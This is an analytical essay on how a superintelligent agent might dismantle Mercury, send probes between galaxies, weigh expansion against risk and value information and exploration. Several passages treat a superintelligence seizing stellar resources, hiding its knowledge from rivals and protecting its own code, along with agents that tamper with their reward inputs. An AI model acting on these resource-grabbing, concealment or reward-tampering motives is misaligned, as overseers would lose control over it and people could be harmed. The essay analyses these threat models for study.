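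Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. But nobody can use the Sun's whole output until the swarm exists, so the work has to begin small, with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Their power digs up material and throws it into space, where automated factories turn it into collectors, which beam more power back to the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

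- a third of the sunlight that hits a collector arrives as usable power
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet
- half of the material is good enough for collectors
- it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in the right orbit.

On these figures, a square kilometer of collectors can lift enough material in five years to make several hundred more. Growing from the first square kilometer to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

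Because growth is this fast, most of the inputs have little effect on the result. Halving the collectors' efficiency would delay completion by only a few years. Slower factories would matter more, since the job would take a few centuries if processing took fifty years instead of five.

Heat makes the 31-year timetable too uncertain to rely on in a forecast. Only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, so the whole job uses about 1.8 × 10^31 joules. If just one percent of that became heat at the planet during the final four years, Mercury's surface would reach roughly 4,000 °C, well above the boiling point of iron. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling the core might be difficult, but they don't calculate how that would affect the schedule. An agent could process the material elsewhere, or spread the work over a thousand years or more, which is still very quick by astronomical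 standards.

Automation matters more than any of these numbers, because the doublings depend on factories that can build more factories. Present industry is a long way from that. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that carries about 120 kilowatts of computing hardware, and that the company hopes to launch up to a million of them. A million would draw 120 gigawatts, about three parts in 10^16 of the Sun's output, and factories on Earth would have to make them.

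### Probes

The probes that leave the solar system can be small. Each carries a replicator, which can build copies of itself and other equipment from whatever it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI, noting that a one-gram acorn contains what it needs to build an oak tree. Nobody knows how to make such a machine, so they also do the calculations for a 500-ton replicator based on a cautious 1980 design.

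The launchers stay at home. Long rows of electromagnets, or perhaps lasers, use the swarm's power to fling the probes out, so a probe needs fuel only for braking. The amount of fuel follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the probe's mass at launch and m₁ is the mass of the replicator left at the end. For a nuclear fission rocket, u is about 4 percent of the speed of light. Stopping from half the speed of light requires a probe about a million times heavier than its replicator, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-ton probe. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 35 tons.

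| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies in reach | Swarm output needed, 30-gram replicator | Swarm output needed, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
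| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Each time is how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to launching. The six hours in the title come from the fusion row. The probes in the last row have no braking rockets because the expansion of the universe slows them on the way, which works only for very distant galaxies. A probe can fly straight to another galaxy instead of hopping from star to star, since a longer trip mostly means a longer wait. When it arrives, its replicator builds a new swarm and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

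By their own account, the weakest assumptions concern the rockets' efficiency and the dust between galaxies. Both sit inside exponentials. If the fission rocket turned half as much of its fuel into energy, each probe would have to be about 300 times heavier. Dust is worse. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

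exp(distance × cross-section of the probe × density of dangerous grains)

which comes to 31 for the farthest galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40. With ten times as much dust, it would be 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. They concede that leaving our own group of galaxies would then be problematic. Even on their assumptions, dust inside the Milky Way might force the agent to launch from staging posts outside it.

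None of this would stop a superintelligence from spreading through the rest of the Milky Way. Ivliev considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about half a day's output from a large power station, and it could cross the galaxy in roughly ten million years. So the case for reaching other stars is much stronger than for reaching billions of galaxies.

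### The affectable universe

Even a perfect probe could not reach everything we can see. Space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and on the standard view the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves here today will therefore take longer and longer to get from one galaxy to the next, and it will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that something leaving here now could reach. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe.

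The limit moves inward because a later departure leaves less time before the gaps become too wide to cross. If we measure distances by where the galaxies are today, light that set out at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light-years in total. It has already covered 46.4 billion, which leaves 16.5 billion for light that sets out today. Light that sets out next year will have about one light-year less.

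A year's delay therefore puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is only one part in five billion of the total.

| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Almost none (only the 55 in our own group) |

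Ord concludes that the retreat of the galaxies is little reason to rush. A civilization that cares about all these galaxies should wait a year if doing so raises its chance of success by more than one part in five billion, or makes its spacecraft faster by the same proportion. The same goes for a patient superintelligence, though it might hurry for other reasons, such as fear of rivals.

Speed matters far more than the date of departure. An agent that maintains a tenth of the speed of light gets a tenth as far in every direction as it would at light speed, and so reaches only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's partly because their probes coast, and the expansion of space slows coasting probes. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

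Ord's limits depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant or nearly so. That assumption is less secure than when he wrote. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the evidence that dark energy changes over time at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, and *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), from a survey that maps millions of galaxies, gives a similar range. Physicists normally want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery, and Lahav and Shah translate 3.2 sigma into odds of about five to one. In the model of changing dark energy that they plot, dark energy fades and the expansion is slowing again in about six billion years. If that slowdown lasts, the affectable universe has no edge, and a late starter can eventually reach any galaxy, though it may find only burnt-out stars there. The loss from delay would then be even smaller than in Ord's table.

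### The Sun as a store of matter and energy

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm collects only the Sun's light. Nearly all the matter within four light-years is in the Sun, but Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as starlight. Matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7 percent of its mass as light, so an agent that could drop the Sun's matter into a small black hole might get over fifty times as much energy as its starlight would provide. The matter would also be useful for building things, including computers.

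The Sun turns about four million tons of mass into light every second. If left alone, in several billion years it will shed a large part of its remaining hydrogen into space unburned. An agent that took the Sun apart could store the hydrogen and burn it when it needed the energy.

Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface and out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10^11 joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 6 × 10^14 joules, enough to lift some 3,000 kilograms. But dismantling the whole Sun would take as much energy as it emits in tens of millions of years, so the work would be slow if it relied on sunlight. To finish sooner, the agent would need fusion plants that together produced more power than the Sun, and some way to get rid of their heat. This is physically possible, but the engineering is much more speculative than mining Mercury.

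The Sun burns roughly a ten-billionth of its lifetime fuel each year, so an agent could take its time over the design without losing much.

### Is one star system enough?

The planetary scientist Kevin Hand, in *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), doubts that a superintelligence would want to go far. Humans explore for resources, freedom and curiosity, he writes, and becoming superintelligent would largely satisfy the last two. Resources would still matter, but at some point a single star system should have enough matter and energy for any calculation or simulation. A machine that repairs itself also has no need to reproduce. It would have to move once, before the Sun dies, to an M-dwarf, a small, dim star that burns for far longer. After that it could stay there and run simulations, and it could send robots into a black hole if it wanted to test its theory of them.

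The claim about "any calculation" is too strong. There is always a longer calculation, such as computing more digits of π, and an agent that wants as many digits as possible never has enough hardware. Hand's argument works for agents that reach a point where extra resources no longer help them achieve their goals.

Sending the robots is not clearly an alternative to expansion. The nearest known black hole is more than 1,500 light-years away, so robots sent there would have to repair themselves for thousands of years and perhaps build their instruments on arrival. Machines that can do that are close to being able to replicate themselves, so whether they set up a colony would depend on their instructions.

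Hand is right that bigger isn't always better, and comparing two agents shows how much this could matter. Let R be an agent's resources, measured in Suns. One agent has the utility function U = R, so every additional Sun is worth as much as the first. The other has U = R/(R + 0.01), which rises quickly and then levels off just below 1.

| Resources | R, in Suns | Linear agent: U = R | Satiable agent: U = R/(R + 0.01) |
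|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 0.000003 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |
| All the planets | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.12 |
| The Sun | 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| A large galaxy's stars | 10^11 | 10^11 | 1.000 |

Suppose each agent owns one Sun and can stake it on a gamble that yields 10^11 Suns if it succeeds and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the linear agent's expected utility is p × 10^11 if it gambles and 1 if it declines, so it accepts whenever p is above one in a hundred billion. The satiable agent already has a utility of 0.990 and can't get above 1, so it accepts only if the chance of failure is below about 1 percent.

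That makes the satiable agent cautious, but it would still send probes if that were safe. The gain of 0.01 is tiny, but the resources it gives up are worth almost nothing to it. The fusion probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan have a combined mass of only about 23 billion tons, or one part in 10^17 of the Sun. Diminishing returns limit how much danger an agent will accept to expand, but they stop it from expanding only if expansion is dangerous or has some other drawback for it.

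The same agent would accept far greater risks before it owns a Sun. With only the Earth's mass, its utility is 0.0003, and it would accept a 99.97 percent risk of losing everything for a chance at the Sun. Even all the planets together would raise its utility only to 0.12. An agent can therefore be nearly indifferent to the rest of the galaxy and still take almost as much risk as a linear agent to gain the solar system.

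This depends on the 0.01, the amount of resources at which the agent is half satisfied, which is about ten times the mass of Jupiter. If we replace it with a millionth of the Earth's mass, the agent is 99.9999 percent satisfied with the Earth alone and would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk to gain everything else. Hand's loner needs goals that level off early, and superintelligence doesn't guarantee that. An agent's final goal could also include staying in one place, and it might then refuse even free resources.

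### Time, distance and unreliable copies

Distant resources take a long time to arrive, so an agent that discounts the future values them less. Suppose an agent values resources linearly and counts each year 1 percent less than the year before. A hundred billion Suns that arrive in 2,520 years are worth the same to it as one Sun today. Other galaxies are millions of light-years away, so their resources are worth practically nothing to it.

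An agent that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would still have reason to expand to nearby stars. Ivliev estimates that there are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. Probes at half the speed of light could reach all of them within 200 years, when each would still be worth 13 percent of what it would be worth today. Together they would be worth more than 1,300 star systems available now, ignoring the time it takes to build anything on arrival. This discount rate would therefore limit expansion to our part of the galaxy. A much steeper rate could stop it at the solar system. For instance, an agent that discounts by 1 percent for every second of its own operation would give practically no weight to anything more than an hour in the future.

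An agent that steeply discounts the future can still harm its surroundings. It lacks a patient agent's reason to wait, so whatever is close and quick to use becomes relatively more attractive.

According to Ord, a probe that goes more than 8.2 billion light-years can never return or send back a signal, even at the speed of light. Matter beyond that distance is therefore useless to an agent that cares only about what happens in the solar system. All of it would still be useful to an agent that wants paperclips to exist anywhere.

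A message to the Andromeda galaxy and back takes about five million years, so replicators that far away have to act on their own, and they might stop doing what the agent wants. Ord warns that a civilization's values could drift until something very different had taken its place. Sandberg said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that our descendants will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so we may want to settle some things beforehand.

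Armstrong and Sandberg are more optimistic about control. If probes fly straight to their targets, only two or three generations of replicators separate home from any star, which leaves few opportunities for copying errors or for natural selection to favor greedier settlers. A superintelligence could also check its copies far more carefully than people can check their children. But exact copying isn't enough to keep a mind loyal, because identical copies will learn different things and face different situations. If their goals refer to themselves ("keep me running"), they may be in conflict from the start.

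The effect on expansion again depends on the utility function. If a galaxy's copies had only a one-in-ten chance of staying loyal, the linear agent would still expect ten billion Suns from them, and it would send them unless disloyal copies could do it comparable damage. The satiable agent would be deterred if the chance of copies coming back and destroying it were above 1 percent. It might prefer simple robots that can observe but not reproduce, which is close to what Hand describes.

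### Rivals

Hand's loner has the neighborhood to itself. An agent with rivals has to consider what they will do with any resources it leaves behind.

Suppose the satiable agent expects a 5 percent chance that, if it stays at home, a rival will grow strong enough to destroy it. The rival could be an alien civilization, another AI from Earth or one of the agent's own runaway copies. The agent's expected utility from staying is then 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. If expanding would remove the threat, the agent will accept a risk of about 6 percent to expand, compared with 1 percent before, even though it values extra resources no more than it did.

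Armstrong and Sandberg think this kind of reasoning could make even contented civilizations expand. Each might be happy to leave the universe alone, but none can be sure that the others will, and a defensive move by one looks like an attack to the rest. A ruling group might also want to reach distant galaxies before any dissidents do, since dissidents with enough of a head start can never be caught. They add that spreading out protects a civilization from local disasters like supernovas.

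Rivals can also make expansion more dangerous, since a launch might provoke an attack. An agent might agree to limits if it could verify that others were keeping to them. In general, though, rivals give agents a reason to expand even when diminishing returns would otherwise stop them.

Expansion for defense needn't use up much matter. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that sit unobtrusively in every galaxy to prevent anyone else from taking over. An agent could in principle occupy billions of star systems and leave nearly all their matter where it is.

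### What the silent sky shows

If expansion is this easy, why hasn't anyone done it already? This is the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart calculated that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through our galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, a tiny fraction of its age of about ten billion years (Centauri Dreams, *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem*, 2026). Armstrong and Sandberg extend the question to other galaxies. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies.

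Astronomers have looked for large projects as well as for visitors. A Dyson swarm has to get rid of the energy it absorbs, so it should glow in the infrared. Project Hephaistos screened about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and picked out seven with an unexplained glow of this kind, according to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026). In July 2026, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues reported in *Project Hephaistos* that the James Webb Space Telescope had traced the infrared light from two of the seven to dusty galaxies far behind the stars, which older telescopes could not separate from them. Another paper from the project, *Project Hephaistos III* (2026), treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven and for three more candidates found since.

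Searches for swarms around all the stars of a galaxy have also found nothing. The largest covered around three million galaxies. If a search of N objects finds no examples, then with 95 percent confidence, no more than about 3/N of such objects are examples. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies this rule to waste heat. For three million galaxies, the limit is about one in a million. But according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), the null result excludes only galaxies whose stars are completely enclosed by very cold collectors. The search would have missed a galaxy with swarms around a tenth of its stars. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) reports a similar limit from radio surveys, at most one in a million moderately large galaxies, but only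 for civilizations that broadcast with the power of an entire galaxy.

Highly visible, galaxy-wide industry is therefore very rare. How much this tells us about the motives of superintelligences depends on how many there have been. Suppose that, on average, N of them arise where we could have seen the results by now, and that each expands visibly with probability f. The chance of an empty sky is then about e^(−Nf). If N is 1,000, f has to be below 0.3 percent for an empty sky to have even a 5 percent chance. If N is 0.001, the sky will almost certainly be empty even if every superintelligence expands visibly. N is uncertain by many factors of ten. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord have argued that we know so little about how life begins and develops that it is plausible we are alone.

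*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. This proves very little, because it assumes that other civilizations have built advanced machines and that a machine must be conscious to colonize anything. A replicator needs working instructions but not consciousness, and bacteria spread very well without thinking.

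Expansion could also escape notice. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. Ivliev expects advanced civilizations to send small, quiet probes for observation and insurance. Even a conspicuous expansion gives little warning if it is fast, since its light doesn't travel much faster than its probes. Ord calculates that an expansion moving at half the speed of light would already be halfway here when it first became visible. Expansion may also be patchy. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) notes that some simulations of galactic settlement end with populated clusters next to empty regions. An empty neighborhood therefore doesn't prove that the whole galaxy is empty.

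Others explain the silence by what AIs would want. Ivliev describes a 2026 article in which the astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggests that rational AIs would see no point in expansion driven by prestige or romance. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who write that evolution without natural selection "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all." Both claims may be true of many machines. But prestige was never the main reason to expect expansion, and an AI indifferent to romance could still want energy or safety. Natural selection may also persist, because if some machines copy themselves across the galaxy and others don't, most machines will soon be descendants of those that did.

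Explaining the Fermi paradox with Hand's loners raises the same difficulty. If superintelligences are common, nearly all of them, across millions of galaxies and billions of years, must have stayed at home or kept quiet, whatever goals their makers gave them. If they are rare, the sky would be silent whether or not they are loners, and one built on Earth could be the first to expand.

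## Why it would gather information, and when it would stop looking

An agent that can send probes to either of two stars will usually do better if it studies both stars first. The value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before acting. How much a superintelligence would observe depends on how this value compares with the resources that observing uses up.

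### Good's theorem

Good's 1967 theorem, the forerunner of Tarsney's result about free information, states that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

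Suppose the agent has to choose among several acts and doesn't know which of several hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Let u(j, i) be the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. If the agent chooses at once, it picks the act with the highest average, so its expected utility is

max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × u(j, i)

If it first makes an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, it can choose a different act after each result. Its expected utility is then

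Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × u(j, i)]

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, for these reasons:

1. Let A be the best act if the agent doesn't look.
2. The agent could look, ignore the result and do A anyway. Averaged over the possible results, its probabilities after looking equal its probabilities before, so this plan is worth exactly as much as doing A at once.
3. After each result the agent will in fact do whatever is best given that result, which is at least as good as doing A.
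4. Looking is therefore at least as good as not looking. It is strictly better unless A would still be a best choice after every possible result.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that wants to maximize the nation's total after-tax income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that works best there. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because any state where the national regime works best will get that one.

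### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent must guess whether state A or state B holds. State A has a probability of 0.6, and a right guess is worth 1. Without a test, the agent guesses A and expects 0.60. A test that is right 80 percent of the time raises this to 0.80, because the agent does best to guess whichever state the test indicates.

A second, independent test of the same kind adds much less. If the two tests disagree they cancel out, and the agent goes back to guessing A. So when A is true it guesses right unless both tests are wrong (a probability of 0.96), and when B is true it guesses right only if both tests are right (0.64). Its expected payoff is

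0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.832

| Tests | Expected payoff before costs | Added by the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.911 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.031 |

If each test costs 0.05, the agent should run one and stop, since the second costs more than it adds. But the third test adds more than the second. At 0.04 per test, the second still isn't worth running by itself, but the second and third together cost 0.08 and add 0.096, so an agent that has to order its tests in advance should order three. Before stopping because the next test costs more than it adds, the agent should therefore check whether a longer series would add more than it costs.

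The same arithmetic shows why an agent with a lot at stake would gather much more information than a person does. Raising the chance of a right guess from 0.911 to 0.942 is worth only about three cents if the prize is a dollar. If the prize is the best use of a star, the agent could justify using resources worth up to 3 percent of the star's value on that one test.

Once an agent has learned a fixed fact, like the mass of Mercury, it doesn't need to learn it again, but what it knows about a rival's plans can soon be out of date. It could therefore finish studying geology and still have to watch its rivals for as long as they matter to it.

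### When looking makes things worse

Good's theorem covers only free observations, and Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" excludes every cost, including time and lost opportunities. Even a free observation can be a bad idea if one of the theorem's other assumptions fails.

One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind having the information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing a book, who has reason not to find out who the villain of a crime novel is because knowing would spoil the suspense.

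The theorem also assumes that looking doesn't affect anything the agent's success depends on. This can fail when others react to what the agent knows. Suppose the agent and a rival AI both want an asteroid, but each would rather give it up than fight over it. If the rival knows that the agent will see the rival's fleet leave, it can launch first, and the agent's best response is to stay away. The rival wouldn't have this advantage if it knew that the agent couldn't see the launch. The agent may therefore be better off without a telescope, or with one that nobody knows about. The assumption can also fail when others predict whether the agent will look. Schwarz imagines a reliable predictor who leaves you $2 if she expects you not to look out of the window and only $1 if she expects you to look.

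Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which the observation is inexact. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to the true one and its two neighbors. Bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, so neither is worth buying before looking. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the observer buys the bet on "even" and loses. She would lose in the same way at every position, but only because she can't tell exactly what she has learned from the glance. If she could, she would work out that the hand is at 53, since no other position leaves those three possibilities. A machine that can read its sensors' output exactly should be able to reason this way, so this is probably less of a problem for an AI than for a person.

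Their last counterexample drops the assumption that people maximize expected utility. Many people would rather have a 10 percent chance of $5 million than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Yet the same people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In at least one of these choices, free but partial news about the draw could lead them to choose an option they now reject, so they may prefer not to hear it.

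Of these exceptions, the reactions of others matter most for a superintelligence. They more often give it a reason to hide what it knows than a reason to avoid learning it, because rivals can respond only to observations they detect or predict. These reactions hardly matter to an agent with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Exploration and exploitation

Often an agent can only find out how good an option is by trying it, and that takes time it could have spent on one that already works. This is the trade-off between exploration, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the best option found so far.

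Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.6 on every pull. There is a one-in-four chance that a second, untried lever always gives 1; otherwise it always gives nothing. Trying the second lever once yields 0.25 on average, which is 0.35 less than the first lever. If it does give 1, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on every later pull, so the expected gain from the trial is 0.1 per later pull. The trial is therefore worthwhile if at least four more pulls follow it. If there are no later pulls, exploring is pointless. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) bases a training method on this principle. The longer an agent expects to keep going, the more it should experiment, and it should do most of this early, while it still has time to use the results.

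Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another online supplement to their book. They imagine an agent that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cheesecake counting for more, and that can't calculate the best recipe in advance. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them to test every plausible kind of cheesecake, without making the same one twice. Once the expected improvements were negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. A human would find this boring, but nothing in the agent's goal penalizes boredom. Its technology wouldn't stagnate early either, because it would have used the same galaxy to investigate any technology that might help.

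The experiment uses only a billionth of the agent's resources, so it is worth running if it improves the average cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. The million-year delay could be a far greater loss. On Ord's figures, an agent that waits that long before setting out loses about 0.02 percent of the galaxies it could have reached, or some 200,000 out of a billion. But the agent doesn't have to wait, because it needs matter and energy whichever recipe is best. It can send out its probes at once, transmit the recipe later, and delay only the steps that depend on the result.

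### Curiosity as a means and as an end

The cheesecake-eater investigates a great deal without being curious in the human sense. People often enjoy finding things out and value knowledge for its own sake, so knowledge is partly a final goal for them. A very intelligent agent would miss facts it needs if it had no interest in new things, but it could be interested in them only because they help it reach its other goals.

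Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could seek information without enjoying it, because it can work out that the information is likely to be useful. One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they don't foresee, such as buried treasure found by someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity. They reply that an agent could notice from past cases that investigating oddities sometimes turns up something valuable, and make a policy of it. For example, it might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discolored ground only when digging takes little effort. It could then refine the policy much faster than evolution refined human curiosity, which still makes stories about Thor more appealing than the physics of lightning.

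They also argue that an agent that lacked curiosity would have no reason to acquire it. If it wants titanium cubes, any resources it spent on discovery for its own sake would not go toward making cubes. They compare the change to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors, when you already open them whenever you need to get into the car.

Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent doesn't need curiosity as a separate goal to seek information. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) found that agents trained only to collect reward still sought information in simple gambling games and small grid worlds, provided they had a memory and the environment had regularities they could learn.

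The best reply is that training could make curiosity one of an agent's final goals long before the agent is clever enough to calculate the value of information for itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues studied which reward functions lead an agent to succeed across many environments, as evolution might select them. They found that the best ones can make the agent do some things for their own sake. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), an agent that can't see or plan far enough may do better at a task by pursuing a substitute reward than by pursuing only the task's own. Evolution probably gave humans their curiosity in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that large language models, too, may end up with useful strategies mixed into their final goals.

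They still expect that an AI with a basic drive toward curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, which is less convincing. If curiosity is only a habit that serves the agent's other goals, the agent has reason to replace it. But if the agent values discovery for its own sake, their argument about the pill applies in reverse, because the agent would foresee that removing its curiosity would lead to fewer of the discoveries it now wants. Bostrom's goal-content integrity implies that it should keep that goal.

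So both sides can be right, since one is talking about what a mature agent would choose to add to its goals and the other about what training might leave there. Training needn't leave much. Engineers who give a program an extra reward for exploring usually want that reward to vanish once it has done its work. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls for bonuses that fade to zero when the agent understands its surroundings. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't show that an AI would be curious, and whoever expects a curious one has to point to something in how it was made. (Whether a curious AI would value humans is a further matter.)

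### Agents that want only knowledge

Some theorists have defined agents whose only final goal is to learn. How these agents would behave depends heavily on what "learning" means. The definitions build on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every environment a computer program could generate. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked what agents with different goals would do if they could tamper with their own inputs. An agent that wants reward sets its reward signal to the maximum. One that wants to predict its observations correctly feeds itself an easily predictable sequence and stops observing the world. They argued that only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting reason to tamper with its inputs. In an interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial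 General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explained that an agent can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in. A knowledge-seeking agent also has no trade-off between exploration and exploitation, since it only wants to explore.

The first version sought observations that it couldn't predict, so Orseau admitted that it might stare forever at a television tuned to no channel. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, placed agents of this kind in a grid world next to a tile that emitted random signals, and they watched the tile and stopped exploring. Simpler forms of artificial curiosity have the same weakness. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), a reward for rare observations makes an agent keep a random display running, even though it already knows the odds and learns nothing about the world.

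Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved the problem by rewarding changes in what the agent believes. Let w(ν) be the probability that the agent gave to hypothesis ν before an observation and w′(ν) the probability it gives afterward. The information gain is

IG = Σ w′(ν) × log₂ [w′(ν) / w(ν)]

If a box is equally likely to hold a red ball or a blue one, opening it raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the other to 0, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening it again gains nothing. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair also gains nothing, because the result, though unpredictable, doesn't make any hypothesis more or less likely. An agent that maximizes expected information gain therefore ignores noise. Orseau and colleagues proved that it also avoids inescapable traps and learns to predict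 the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

A superintelligence with this goal would run experiments as well as observe, because experiments usually distinguish between hypotheses faster than passive observation does. It would need instruments, energy and computers, and would have about as much reason to get them as a paperclip-maker has to get metal. According to Ring and Orseau, it would take an interest in every part of its environment and would protect its own code, because an agent that loses its intelligence stops learning. The formula includes no penalty for damaging the things the agent studies.

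Under this formula, the agent does have some reason for restraint. It learns nothing by boiling the oceans if it can already predict the result. It would also want to study a coral reef before dismantling it, because dismantling it first would destroy information. But once it had learned what it could from the reef, it would have no further reason to keep it.

This agent might also run out of things to learn. If it starts with a million equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits of information. Once it knows which hypothesis is true, every action is equally good to it. A real universe has vastly more to find out, since a complete hypothesis would have to specify where everything is and what it will do next, but the agent can still run out of things to learn about each part of it.

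### The danger of trying everything

Exploration can also destroy the agent. Many results in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

They considered agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually behave as well as possible from wherever they then are. They also assumed that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent can't get near-maximum reward forever. They proved that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent permanently loses all recognizable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

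The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything, without end. Suppose it gave up on some course of action after the thousandth attempt. There is a computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in which attempt 1,001 leads to lasting high reward. An agent with the guarantee has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up. The second step is that if one of the things it keeps trying carries some minimum chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival shrinks toward zero as the attempts add up. With a 1 percent risk per attempt, the chance of survival is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

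An agent can count as "incapacitated" merely because it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues reason that an advanced agent in this position must have lost many other abilities too, much as a hospital patient can't have a pen if staff are afraid of what she might do with it. That is plausible for a robot in a cell. But it would hardly be a disaster for a superintelligence, which might make its own destruction impossible and keep most of its other powers.

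A more important limit is that a sensible agent does not need the guarantee. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was right never to test it. AIXI would behave the same way, because it weighs each experiment by how likely it is to be useful, and it may at some point stop experimenting.

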